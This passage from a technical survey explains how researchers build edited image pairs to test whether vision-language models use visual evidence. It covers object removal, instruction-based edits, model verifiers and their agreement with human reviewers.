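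S_E ∩ (S_I \ S_QA),

where S_I is the set of objects in the image, S_QA the set named in the question or answer, and S_E the set named in the explanation. So the explanation doesn't protect an object here. It marks the object as a target. Yeh and colleagues wanted to attack models that explain their answers, and an object that people cite as a reason is a promising thing to remove.

In one of their examples, the question is "Is this an old photo?" and the answer is no. The human explanation mentions crisp, vibrant colours and a man in modern clothes. After the people were removed, the small model they tested still answered "no", but explained that the picture was in black and white, although it was in colour. The colours were enough to preserve the answer, but the man was also evidence, and the mention rule would have classed him as irrelevant.

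For another picture, the model first answered that a stretch of water was not the ocean. Removing a dog from the picture changed that answer. This looks like a genuine false flip, because a person had pointed out that the far shore was close by.

After these removals, the model's accuracy on the two datasets was 70.1% and 33.3%, compared with 72.6–74.1% and 36.8–38.7% after two attacks that disturb the image without removing anything. Yeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's dependence on superficial cues. But their method deliberately removes things that people gave as reasons for their answers, so some of the lost accuracy may come from images that no longer show enough to answer the question. Answer-preserving edits should instead remove only objects in S_I \ (S_QA ∪ S_E). Even that rule would fail to protect some evidence, since people rarely write down every reason.

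### Better outlines and better erasers

Later researchers still removed known objects but improved how they found and erased them. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, did not use COCO's hand-drawn outlines because many missed part of the object, which would then stay in the picture. They gave COCO's bounding boxes to SAM, a model that traces objects, enlarged the resulting masks and filled them with LaMa, an inpainter that they found better at removal than the diffusion models they tried. People then repaired any remaining traces, such as a shadow or the tip of a cat's tail, because a tail suggests a cat to both models and people.

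From 500 photographs they made 1,727 edited ones and asked whether various objects were in each. Such questions make it much easier to tell whether an edit affects the answer. "Is there an apple?" concerns only the apple, so erasing the apple changes the correct answer, while erasing a chair preserves it. A single removal can therefore supply both kinds of edited pair, depending on which object the question names.

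The 2024 models did far worse on the answer-changing pairs. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, answered that the object was present in 96.4% of cases before its removal and 72.2% afterwards. For Shikra, the best model tested, the figures were 83.9% and 31.6%. When the question was about another object, the models changed their answers only 5–7% of the time, but much of this stability came from answering "yes" regardless of the edit.

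In *Behind the Magic, MERLIM*, Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues (2023) worked on a larger scale and kept COCO's outlines. They removed one instance at a time from 4,183 photographs, which gave 31,373 edited ones. As in CV-VQA, the count of that kind of object should fall by exactly one. They also asked models to list everything visible. One model listed a small tennis racquet in a cluttered scene, and listed it again after the inpainter had removed it. The first list was correct, so an ordinary test would have credited the model with seeing the racquet. Villa and colleagues call this a hidden hallucination.

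Builders no longer need COCO's categories either. According to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), recent systems find the object from a written description, trace it with a segmentation model and inpaint the hole, so they can remove anything someone can name. Some builders still start from COCO's photographs, as in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which turns a photograph into two views, one showing only the object and the other only its surroundings. In one variant, an inpainter fills the hole where the object was.

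The newest erasers also remove an object's effects on its surroundings. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared three tools for deleting vehicles and other key objects from road scenes. ObjectClear was clearly the best, with an average rating of 4.61, apparently because it also removes shadows, reflections and glare. It still failed sometimes, so the researchers discarded flawed scenes, such as those where a car had vanished but the red glow of its taillights remained.

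A missing part is harder for models to detect than a missing object, because the rest of the object makes the part likely to be there. A kettle without a spout, for example, is much more unusual than a kitchen without a kettle. Luo and colleagues made 64% of their missing-part pictures with Nano Banana 2 and the rest with a manual erasing tool. In 73 of the 452 pictures, all nine of the 2026 models they tested missed the absence, and in 72 all nine noticed it. Telling the models that an object detector had failed to find the part helped every model, but 44–85% of their original errors remained, depending on the model.

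### Removing objects to find out which ones matter

People who build edited image pairs decide in advance which objects are relevant, but *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) uses removal to measure relevance. It tests whether the objects that matter most to a model's description of a scene also matter most to people's descriptions. Its measure, counterfactual semantic saliency, is how much the meaning of a description changes when an object is removed.

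GPT-4o lists the objects in a photograph, and SAM 3 traces them. The program merges nearby masks that have the same label, so that a group of candles arranged in a heart counts as one object. It discards masks that cover more than 30% of the image (the limit in 2019 was 10%) and enlarges the remaining masks. Nano Banana 2 then receives the photograph with one object tinted red and an instruction to remove only that object.

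The model under test describes the original and the edited picture five times each, in one sentence. Another model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The saliency of object o is

CSS(o) = 1 − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ cos(E(dⱼ), E(d′ₖ)),

where N is 5, dⱼ and d′ₖ are descriptions of the original and edited pictures, E gives a sentence's embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. If removing a lamp leaves the descriptions much as they were, the lamp scores close to zero. It won't score exactly zero, because a model seldom describes even the same picture in the same words five times, but this variation affects every object in the scene and matters little to their order.

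The dataset has 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions, with three to six removals per scene. 227 people wrote 16,603 usable descriptions, and nobody saw two versions of the same scene. Wen and colleagues checked how often the most important object in a scene was the same for each of 19 models as for a group of people. The models matched the people in 57–65% of scenes, compared with 73% for a second group of people and about 25% for picking an object at random. All 19 models did worse when the team repeated the removals with a different inpainter.

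The models' descriptions depended more than people's on objects that were large, central or visually striking, and less on whether the object was a person. In one scene, removing a fishing rod changed people's interpretation the most, because the fishing equipment then looked like a pile of trash. The rod was not the most important object for any of the models, and removing a white bird that took up far more of the picture changed their descriptions more.

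Wen and colleagues conclude that excessive sensitivity to size is the main cause of the gap, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Models that were more sensitive to size tended to agree less with people (correlation −0.61, p = 0.02). However, this was the strongest correlation among the four attributes tested, and it would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold after a strict correction for four tests.

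A low score can also have more than one cause. When the fishing rod was removed, some models apparently worked out from the remaining gear that someone had been fishing, while others described the rod as if it were still there. The first response is a sensible inference and the second is a hallucination, but both leave the description almost unchanged. Asking directly whether there is a fishing rod in the picture would separate them, because that question has an answer key and the scene descriptions don't.

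## Editing an image by instruction so that a chosen answer becomes true

Erasing objects can produce only a few new answers, by turning a "yes" into a "no" or lowering a count. An instruction-based editor can produce many more, so a dataset builder can choose a wrong answer first and then edit the image until that answer is right.

Suppose a photograph shows a man with an umbrella, and the question is what he is holding. The builder picks "a newspaper" as the new answer and asks the editor to replace the umbrella with a newspaper. If the edit works, the builder already knows the correct answer for the new picture. Multiple-choice questions make it easy to pick a new answer because they already include plausible wrong ones. In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) instead use wrong answers given by the model they want to train.

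### Picking a wrong answer that one edit can make true

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* builds its dataset, CW-Bench, starting from 5,079 multiple-choice questions in five existing collections. For each question, a planner (the vision-language model Qwen3.8-27B) receives the image, the options and the correct answer. It looks for one wrong option that a single local edit to one object or attribute can make true, then writes the instruction for that edit.

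Many wrong options are unsuitable as targets for the edit. Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a café and the question is what is on the table. The correct answer is a glass of water, and the wrong options are a glass of gin, a contact lens and a sandwich. Gin looks like water, so both answers would remain plausible after the edit. A contact lens would be too small to see clearly. The sandwich is therefore the only suitable option. The planner must also reject any option that needs a new camera viewpoint or a major rearrangement of the scene, such as one about the back of a bus when the photograph shows the front. If every option fails, the planner returns none.

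The planner has to name what is in the picture now, where it is, and what it should become, keeping the same pose, size and position. The planner must also ask for the material and style to match the original and list what should stay unchanged. For the café picture, the planner might write: "Replace the glass of water on the table in front of the woman with a sandwich of about the same size, in the same place. Match the lighting and photographic style of the original. Keep the woman, her hands, the table, the background and the framing unchanged."

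Saying where the object is helps because editors often fail to find small objects. *DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) also turned wrong options into edit instructions, but used them to test the editors themselves. Most of the target objects covered less than 1% of the picture, and even Gemini 3 Pro frequently failed to locate them. Asked to edit a green scarf, for example, Gemini changed an object in the foreground instead.

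CW-Bench avoids this problem by rejecting tiny details, but Hong and colleagues found a way to keep them. People drew a box around each target, and a program enlarged it to give the editor some context, with proportionally more enlargement for smaller objects. The editor then worked on that crop alone, and the program put the result back into the full picture. This might be worth the effort if the goal is specifically to test whether models notice small things.

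CW-Bench used Qwen-Image-3.0 to edit the images. Editing took 16.94 hours with two workers in parallel, or about 24 seconds per picture for each worker, and cost about 643 yuan (under 100 US dollars). Editing succeeded for 4,396 of the 5,079 questions, though a later automatic check kept only 2,959 pairs. The builders count all 5,079 questions as attempts, so either the planner found a suitable option every time, or the 683 failures include questions for which it found none.

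The edits change colour, shape, number or position, add or remove objects, or alter something that takes general knowledge to recognise. No type of edit dominates. About 70% of the questions concern visible attributes and about 20% concern number. The edit types are rough because a small Qwen model assigned them from the text alone. The planner may also change writing on signs and labels, but the classification has no category for such edits. Its example of a general-knowledge edit, moving a scene to an African setting, is hard to reconcile with the rule that an edit must change only one object or attribute.

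The planner's criteria improve the pairs but narrow the test. CW-Bench includes only evidence that a current editor can change cleanly, so it leaves out questions about fine details or unusual viewpoints. A model that does well on CW-Bench may still fail on those questions.

### Changing one fact and working out the new answer

Zhu and colleagues use a different order when editing existing images for VisualFLIP, first choosing a fact in the picture to change and then working out the new answer. They call these "real-image" pairs, but the images come from MathVision, a collection of mathematics problems with diagrams, and are not ordinary photographs.

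Before editing anything, they try to remove problems that a model could solve from the text alone. They give a model the question twice, once with the picture v and once with random noise n in its place, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer options:

D = Σ P(option | v) · log [P(option | v) / P(option | n)].

D is zero if the picture doesn't change the model's answer probabilities. They drop the problem if D is 0.1 or less. Suppose there are four options and the model gives each 25% when given noise instead of the picture. If the picture raises the correct option to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each, D is about 0.05, so they drop the problem. If it raises the correct option to 60%, D is about 0.27, so they keep it.

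However, D can be low either because the text is enough to answer the question or because the picture is essential and the model can't use it. The filter discards both kinds of problem, although a test of visual evidence should include the second kind.

The remaining problems go through five steps. The team's example is changing a weight from 8 kg to 4 kg, illustrated here with an invented question. A diagram shows a balance with a box marked "8 kg" on the left tray, nothing on the right tray, and a row of loose 2 kg weights on the table. The question is how many loose weights would balance the box, and the answer is four.

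1. A vision-language model lists the objects that matter, with their positions and attributes, such as "O1: left tray, weight = 8 kg". It must not give the answer, and it must mark any uncertain observation as unsure. A person then corrects the list.
2. The model chooses exactly one fact to change. Here, O1 goes from 8 kg to 4 kg.
3. It derives the new answer. Since 4 ÷ 2 = 2, the answer is now two. If no small change gives a definite new answer, it rejects the problem.
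4. It writes a list of things to leave alone, which here includes the trays, the loose weights and their labels.
5. It compresses the plan into one or two sentences: "Change the label on the box in the left tray from 8 kg to 4 kg. Leave the trays, the loose weights and their labels unchanged."

The compressed instruction must not mention the answer or the reasoning. That seems wise, because an editor given the words "the answer should be two" might just draw two loose weights.

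CW-Bench's order would work badly for this example because the new answer, "two", doesn't determine what to change in the diagram. Either the box or each loose weight could become 4 kg. When the question is what a man is holding, by contrast, the new answer describes the edit. For questions that require calculation or several steps of reasoning, it is easier to choose the fact first and derive the answer.

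### What rendering guarantees

Only 172 of VisualFLIP's 687 pairs use a generative editor. The other 515 are the program-drawn puzzles described earlier, which come from 13 hand-written templates. The code draws each picture from the same list of objects and values that the solver uses to compute the answer.

If the balance puzzle were a template, the program would replace the number 8 with 4 in its list. The picture would then certainly show "4 kg", and the answer would be two as long as the solver was correct. The loose weights would look exactly the same because the same code would draw them from the same values. Neither picture would contain traces of an image generator, because the program would not use one.

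A rendered drawing can still be hard to read, and its template can contain mistakes. Three quarters of VisualFLIP is program-drawn puzzles and the rest is edited mathematics diagrams, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles edited photographs.

### Which edits the editors carry out reliably

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports how often different kinds of edits fail. The team had Gemini make 936 edited pictures of five types. Two people who did not know the intended answer reviewed each picture, and the team kept it only if both chose that answer and approved the picture's quality.

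| What the edit changed | Pictures made | Rejected | Pictures made for each one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 9.8% | 1.1 |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 11.1% | 1.1 |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 49.4% | 2.0 |
| Position relative to another object | 208 | 61.5% | 2.6 |
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 63.6% | 2.7 |

The starting pictures may explain some of the differences. Colour and shape edits began with generated pictures that had one central subject, while many position edits began with busier scenes. The team also had a language model choose the position changes that would look most unnatural. All five prompts asked Gemini to preserve the background and lighting, so those requests don't explain the differences.

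The team suggests that image generators favour familiar attributes and arrangements. That can't be the only reason, because a pink tiger is also unfamiliar and the colour edits nearly always passed. Another likely reason is that some edits need less precision. Many shades would make a tiger pink, but an animal with four legs instead of the intended five gives a wrong answer.

Editors also miscount when the request is perfectly ordinary. Lassoued, Loesch and Audigier (2026), in *ABACUS*, asked seven editors to add, remove or replace an exact number of objects in everyday photographs, such as adding three boats. The editors date from 2025, and even the leading ones got the number wrong on most edits. If K is the number requested and d the number delivered, the benchmark scores the count as

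2 · min(d, K) / (d + K).

An editor that adds two boats when asked for four therefore scores 0.67. The best editor, Seedream 4.0, averaged 0.60.

The editors also often overwrote or deleted existing objects of the same kind. Suppose a harbour has five boats and the builder asks for one more. If the editor paints the new boat over an old one, there are still five, but the builder's answer key lists six, so a model that counts correctly is marked wrong. Lassoued and colleagues found that the editors usually preserved the background much better than the objects, so someone glancing at the overall scene could easily miss the mistake.

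How well editors add or remove whole objects depends largely on whether the question is about presence or number. In tests by Hong and colleagues, nine of ten editors scored higher on removing a small object than on recolouring one. All ten scored lowest on changing the number of objects, though that category had only 24 examples. The scores combine following the instruction with preserving the rest of the picture, so they are not success rates.

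Text edits used to be a common weakness, and the evidence on them is now mixed. On small objects, Gemini 3 Pro scored about as well for changing text (66.5 out of 100) as for changing colour (67.0). But *Self-Prompting Diffusion Transformer for Open-Vocabulary Scene Text Editing via In-Context Learning* (2026) lists several faults in recent general-purpose editors, including changing the wrong text, replacing only part of it, losing the original typography and substituting a synonym. Whether a synonym matters depends on the question. If the editor is told to write "CLOSED" on a shop sign and writes "SHUT", the answer to "Is the shop open?" is still no, but the answer key for "What does the sign say?" is wrong.

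Changing a rule is probably the hardest edit for a generator to make reliably. VisualFLIP's examples include rotating a mirror in a diagram of a laser beam and changing the key that matches symbols to answers. None of these studies measures how often editors fail at such changes. However, *Factuality Matters* (2025) tested 15 models on producing and editing charts, diagrams and mathematical figures, and found even the leading commercial systems far from satisfactory. Newer editors may do better, but a program can redraw a mirror at exactly the right angle with very little computation.

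A builder can reasonably use an editor to change colour and shape, and to change presence if the object is easy to find. For number and position, the builder should expect to make two or three pictures for each usable one, or render the scene instead. Vision-language models also often fail on number, so some of the most useful pairs are among the hardest to produce.

### Edits that should leave the answer alone

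An answer-preserving instruction needs as much planning as an answer-changing one. Suppose the question is whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet, and she is. The answer depends on the cyclist's head, so the builder picks something elsewhere to change. The instruction might be: "Change the parked van behind the cyclist from white to dark green. Keep the cyclist, her helmet, the bicycle, the street and the lighting unchanged." The van should cover about as much of the picture as the region in the answer-changing edit. Otherwise, a model may keep its answer only because it failed to detect the change.

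For some questions, changing almost any part of the picture could affect the answer. If the question is which building is tallest, adding a floor to any other building could change the answer. If the question is how many people there are, adding a poster with a face on it could also affect it.

Recolouring the helmet from red to blue makes a harder test because it changes the relevant object but not the answer. A model that has learned to switch its answer whenever the helmet looks different would fail. Builders can also reuse an answer-changing edit by asking about an unrelated part of the picture, as *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* does with CW-Bench.

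Listing what to keep does not guarantee that the editor will keep it, whatever the edit, because the editor redraws the entire picture and the list is just more text that influences the result. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows edits that look plausible but also beautify a person or move an elephant. The instructions in CW-Bench included keeping the framing the same, but the editor returned every picture as a 1,024-pixel square, which meant cropping, stretching or extending any photograph that was not square.

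Edits can go especially wrong when the editor can't find its target. In such cases, GPT-Image-1 tended to change other parts of the picture, and Hong and colleagues gave it only 35 out of 100 for preserving them. Bagel-Think, an open model, also often failed to find the target, but it scored 86 because it usually left the rest of the picture alone. Dataset builders can spot and discard a failed edit much more easily when it changes nothing.

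Giving the editor a mask reduces the problem but may not remove it. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) used one model to trace the target region and another to edit it, but still discarded about 10% of the pictures because the edit had failed or changed something outside the target. To guarantee that the rest of the picture stays identical, the builder has to paste the original pixels back, as described earlier.

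The list can also be too strict. *ConserveEdit* (2026), a method for limiting unwanted changes, points out that an instruction to replace a lamp should allow limited changes to its shadow or reflection, but not to a face or a caption elsewhere. If the builder requires everything except the lamp to stay identical, the edited image may show the new lamp with the old lamp's shadow.

This could spoil the answer in the balance puzzle. Suppose the right tray holds a 5 kg box and the question is which side is heavier. Changing the left label from 8 kg to 4 kg makes the right side heavier, but the beam in the original drawing tilts to the left. If the editor follows an instruction in the list to leave the beam alone, the label and the beam will imply different answers. The edit must also tilt the beam to the right, even though the builder meant to change only one fact.

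## Automatic checks that the correct answer changed

An image editor nearly always returns a picture, whether or not the edit worked. Checking tens of thousands of pictures by hand is expensive, so builders usually give the first round to a vision-language model, called the verifier. It can check four different things:

1. Did the requested edit happen?
2. Is the new answer right for the edited picture?
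3. Is the old answer now wrong?
4. Did the rest of the picture stay the same?

An edit can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle leaning against a blue door, and the question is "What is leaning against the door?" To change the answer from "a bicycle" to "a ladder", the builder writes the instruction "Replace the bicycle leaning against the door with a wooden ladder."

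| Edited picture | Edit done? | New answer right? | Old answer wrong? | Rest the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wooden ladder stands where the bicycle was | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but a second bicycle, half hidden in shadow, still leans against the door | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The ladder is metal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ladder leans against the wall beside the door | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
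| The ladder is correct, but the door is now green | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The metal ladder does no harm, because the answer still changes as planned. The second bicycle is a more serious problem. The editor followed the instruction exactly, but the planner had missed the other bicycle, so the old answer is still defensible. A model that answers "a bicycle" for both pictures would be marked as ignoring the evidence.

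### How DreamRealm checks an edit

Cui and colleagues describe the most detailed automatic procedure. GPT-Image-2 makes the pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does everything else. Each candidate consists of an image, a question, the recorded correct answer and a target, the wrong answer that the edit should make correct.

1. **Screening.** Gemini answers the original question without seeing the recorded answer or the target. If the question is about number, it must count the objects one by one. The procedure drops the candidate if the question is badly defined, if Gemini's answer disagrees with the recorded one, if the target means the same as the recorded answer, or if there is a refusal instead of an answer.
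2. **Planning.** Gemini lists what to change and what to preserve, then writes three instructions, starting with the one that should alter the picture least. It also chooses a type of edit, which can be local, global or a complete redraw from a text description. The redraw is the fallback for the other two.
3. **Synthesis.** GPT-Image-2 carries out the first instruction.
4. **Scoring.** Gemini compares the two pictures, knowing the question and the target, and gives three scores out of five. The edited picture needs at least 4 for edit success, 3 for plausibility and 4 for minimal change.
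5. **Blind check.** Depending on the question and the target, the procedure applies a strict check, a relaxed check or none.

In the strict check, Gemini answers the question from the edited picture without seeing the target answer, then judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. In the relaxed check, it derives a visual feature from the target answer and the planned change, then checks whether the picture shows that feature. Only a "yes" passes. When the procedure skips the check, the picture passes on its scores alone.

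The strict check is by far the most informative because the verifier gets the same picture and question as a model under test. The relaxed check reveals what the verifier is supposed to find, and it may not test the answer at all. For example, the correct answer to "Is a wooden ladder visibly present?" is "yes" even if the ladder is leaning against the wall beside the door.

None of the automatic steps directly tests whether the old answer is now wrong. A strict check can reveal this indirectly, since "a ladder and a bicycle" should not count as equivalent to "a ladder". The relaxed check could easily miss the second bicycle.

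If a picture fails the strict check, GPT-Image-2 makes one more picture with the same instruction and edit type. If a score is too low or the relaxed check fails, the procedure moves on to the redraw and then to the next instruction. With three instructions, two edit types and two attempts at each, each candidate can take up to twelve pictures.

Retries rescue many good candidates, but they also give bad pictures more chances to get through. Suppose GPT-Image-2 can't make a particular edit, and Gemini wrongly accepts 5% of failed pictures. If every rejection is for a low score, the procedure makes up to six pictures. The probability that it accepts at least one is

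1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶ ≈ 26%,

assuming the errors are independent. The edits that are hardest to make get the most retries, so they are also the most likely to enter the dataset by mistake.

The number of pictures the blind check caught is unknown. The team either added the blind-check labels to its combined records afterwards or inferred them from people's later approval, so a pass rate can't be calculated from those records, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. The records list 137,097 successful edits, of which fewer than a third passed human review.

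### The red block

Cui and colleagues also give the full automatic record of one edit. The picture shows a small red cube among other objects, including a large cyan cylinder. The question is "What is the size of the red block?", the recorded answer is "Small" and the target is "Large".

Gemini answered "Small", so the candidate passed the screening. Gemini also rated the edit's difficulty at 4 out of 5, noting that the cube's shape, shadow and reflection could cause trouble. The procedure records this rating but never rejects a candidate because of it. Gemini planned a local edit that would change the cube and preserve the background, lighting and other objects. Its three instructions were to enlarge the cube, to make it about twice as big, and to make it about as tall as the cyan cylinder and adjust its shadow.

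GPT-Image-2 carried out the first instruction in about 23 seconds, and Gemini gave the result 5 out of 5 on all three scores. Gemini then received only the new picture and the question, and answered that the block was large. It judged this answer equivalent to the target. The procedure stored the pair without trying the other two instructions.

Gemini's answer changed with the picture, as it should for an answer-changing edit. But a question about size has very few likely answers, so a match is weaker evidence than it would be for an open question. "Large" is also relative, and the first instruction doesn't specify how big the cube should be. Only the third compares it with another object. If the cube had ended up medium-sized, Gemini might have called it large while a person disagreed.

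### What CW-Bench's filter checked

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* used a simpler filter for its CW-Bench pairs. A model verifier accepted 2,959 of the 4,396 edited pictures (67%), which left pairs for 58% of the 5,079 candidates.

According to the paper, the verifier accepts a pair only if the correct answer changes and the question and the rest of the scene are preserved. However, the prompt printed in the paper's appendix only instructs the verifier to score, from 0 to 1, how faithfully the second picture follows the edit instruction and preserves everything else. The prompt includes both pictures, the edit instruction and a note of what the edit targets, but not the question or the answers. A verifier with only this prompt can't check whether the correct answer changed, and it should give the picture with the second bicycle a score of 1.

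The filter may have included more than this. The same appendix repeats the planner's prompt where the editor's should be, so the verifier prompt it prints may be incomplete. The appendix also doesn't state what score was needed to pass.

The paper reports no human check of the pairs. It states in general terms that the team reviewed all AI-generated content, but does not give the number of reviewers, the sample size or an error rate.

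Qwen3.8-27B, the model behind the planner, was later evaluated on the 594-pair test set. Its answers matched the answer key for 79.3% of the edited pictures, and for both pictures in 57.6% of the pairs. A strict blind check of both pictures with this model would therefore have removed over two fifths of the test set. Some of those pairs are presumably faulty, and others are sound but too hard for the model. Without a human check, we can't tell how many are of each kind.

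The test results are also weak evidence that the filter selected easy edits. Four models not trained on CW-Bench all scored higher on the edited pictures than on the originals, and DeepSeek-V4.1 scored 25 points higher (79.6% against 54.4%). Models usually do worse on unfamiliar images. The edited pictures were probably easier because the planner had to choose a change that would be easy to see, and the verifier kept the pictures that showed it clearly. The originals only needed a multiple-choice question whose recorded answer was among the options.

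### How often verifiers agree with people

*EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025) had three people judge each of 783 edits and compared their majority verdicts with those of models, mostly from 2024. The best model, Gemini 1.5, scored 70.3% at judging whether an edit was accurate. Models were especially poor at catching inaccurate edits. Most caught at most 30% of them, and GPT-4o did best with 47%. Models were no better at noticing whether the rest of the picture had stayed the same. People found an average of six differences between the original and the edited picture, and the best models reported only 12% of them.

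Newer verifiers are better. *VETO* (2026), a study of ways to protect images from AI editing, had five people judge 300 edited pictures. A Gemini model agreed with the majority on 87.0% of them, and a Qwen model on 71.9% of the 285 for which it gave a usable answer. Pairs of people agreed 82.1% of the time. Gemini's higher figure doesn't mean it was more reliable than a person, because a majority of five is a steadier standard than one other individual.

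Some of this agreement is due to chance. If most edits succeed, two judges who usually say "success" will often agree without looking carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.37 for Qwen. Gemini's figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement, so its 87% is good but far from perfect.

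Chan and Allen (2026), in *HYPE-EDIT-1*, found that Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the majority of a five-person panel on about 80% of marketing and design edits. Gemini was stricter and often failed pictures over subtle changes that people accepted. Such errors discard usable pictures but don't put wrong answers in the answer key. Chan and Allen work for Sourceful, whose image editor came first in the benchmark, but people's votes decided the ranking.

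A verifier's score can also depend on things unrelated to the edit. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five model judges on 1,196 edits. All five raised their ratings when given a made-up claim that a majority of other evaluators liked an edit. A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture moved the scores more than changes to the brightness or colour of the whole image. When judges compared two edits, swapping the order reversed up to 60.9% of one model's decisions, while asking that model again in the same order reversed 10.5%.

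A picture near a fixed pass mark could pass or fail by luck, because scores vary between runs. When Huang and colleagues repeated an identical request, the score that Gemini 3.5 Flash gave for following the instruction moved by about 1.4 points out of ten on average, compared with 0.2 for Kimi K2.5. The effect of the invented majority also suggests a reason to prefer blind checks, since a verifier that is shown the target may be biased toward finding it.

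These four studies measured whether an edit was good, not whether it changed the correct answer to a question. The closest comparison is Luo and colleagues' missing-part test, where nine models did far worse than people on the same blind question. Missing parts are a particularly hard case, but the result shows that a strict blind check can fail on a question people find easy.

How much harm a verifier's errors cause also depends on how often the editor fails. In the set of Gemini edits described earlier, people rejected 11% of the pictures with a new animal colour and 64% of those with a new number of legs. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of the good pictures and half of the bad ones. About 6% of the colour pictures it accepts would then be bad, compared with 48% of the leg pictures. A builder who tests a verifier only on easy edits could therefore badly underestimate how many errors remain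 in the hard ones.

### When the planner and the verifier make the same mistake

One model performs nearly all of DreamRealm's five steps, so they aren't independent checks, and a single error can pass every one. In the bicycle example, suppose Gemini can't make out the second bicycle in the shadow. During screening it answers "a bicycle", which is correct. It then plans the replacement without mentioning the second bicycle, gives the finished picture full marks, and answers "a ladder" in the blind check.

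If two checks each miss 20% of the bad pictures, 4% get past both when their errors are independent, and 20% when they miss the same pictures. When the same model does both checks, the rate is probably somewhere in between, since scoring two pictures side by side is a different task from answering a question about one.

Shared errors also remove good pairs. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can't produce an example if the verifier can't diagnose the error, even with the reference answer. Of the 169,944 candidates they selected, 27,297 (16%) never reached the image editor. Some of these probably had badly defined questions or wrong recorded answers, but others must have had sound questions that Gemini got wrong.

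The strict check removes more pairs. A pair passes only if Gemini gave the recorded answer on the original picture and the target answer on the edited one. Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore score close to 100% on the pairs that pass. This matters less for DreamRealm, a training set for much smaller models, than it would for a benchmark.

Luo and colleagues' results show how severe the effect could be. If they had used Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of their nine models, for a strict blind check, they would have discarded the 30% of their edited pictures that exposed the model's weakness. With MiMo v2.6 Pro, they would have discarded 60%.

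Screening on the original picture doesn't prevent this. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used original pictures to check whether models could answer its questions, and GPT-5 got 78.3% right. On the edited versions it got 46.7% right, and 51.3% of its answers matched what is usually true of the object. The prompts were designed to remind the models of the usual answer, so an ordinary blind check should do better. Still, a verifier with this tendency would reject many successful edits because they look unusual.

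Builders can keep more of the hard pairs by having people review pictures that fail only the blind check instead of deleting them, though this costs more. Zhu and colleagues instead drop pairs with "ceiling behavior", presumably those that are too easy for models. This makes a benchmark better at separating models, but its scores become a worse measure of how often models fail in general.

### Checks that make different mistakes

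The simplest remedy is to use a verifier from a different model family. Huang and colleagues used three model validators to check that their stickers and other additions had not changed the quality of the edits. One of the validators came from a different family than any of their judges.

Using a verifier from a different model family removes only the errors peculiar to one family. The nine models that Luo and colleagues tested came from eight companies, yet all nine missed the absent part in 73 of the 452 pictures. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have missed it in about 0.15% of the pictures, or less than one picture in the whole set. So some pictures are hard for nearly every current model, and adding a second or third verifier would not have helped with them.

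Builders can also measure a verifier's errors without asking people, by giving it images for which they already know the correct verdict. Huang and colleagues gave their validators unchanged copies, which they should have passed, and copies with the edited region blurred or partly restored to the original, which they should have flagged. Someone building edited pairs could submit the untouched original as if it were the edit, and a verifier that accepts it is not checking whether anything changed. Partly restored edits are a harder test and closer to the mistakes an editor might make.

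An object detector is less likely to be affected by an instruction's wording, because it receives only a picture and an object name. But Luo and colleagues tried three detectors that accept any object name, and none was usable. They measured how well each detector's confidence separated original pictures from edited ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best, OWLv2, scored 0.64, and Grounding DINO scored 0.49. At its usual threshold, Grounding DINO still reported the missing part in 89% of the edited pictures. Counting whole boats should be easier for a detector than recognizing that a kettle has no spout, but a builder would need to test the detector on pictures with a known count before relying on it.

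The most reliable approach is to determine the answer without a model's judgment. For example, the solver behind Zhu and colleagues' program-drawn puzzles works from a list of objects, so it can't miss a listed object that is half hidden in the image.

Sun and colleagues get a similar guarantee from real medical scans. They start with T1 and FLAIR MRI images of the same brain slice, aligned pixel by pixel, and a mask marking the tumour. They then paste the tumour region of the FLAIR image into the T1 image, using the same kind of masked blend that builders use after inpainting. The question is whether the tumour region matches the surrounding tissue. The edit changes the answer from yes to no by construction, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can see the difference. If a tumour looks much the same in both kinds of scan, the answer key will still list "no" even though a viewer can see little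 evidence for it.

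## Human validation of edited images

Automatic checks leave some wrong answers in the answer key, so most dataset builders also have people review the edited images. The errors these reviewers catch depend largely on the questions they are asked.

Suppose a photograph shows a woman with a handbag, the question is "What is the woman carrying?", and the builder wants the new answer to be "a briefcase". The editor draws a boxy leather bag with a short handle, which some people would call a briefcase and others a handbag.

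The quickest task for a reviewer is to confirm a displayed answer. The reviewer sees the picture, the question and an answer, such as "a briefcase", and says whether the answer is right. Many reviewers would say yes, because the displayed answer suggests how to interpret the bag and nothing prompts them to consider another answer.

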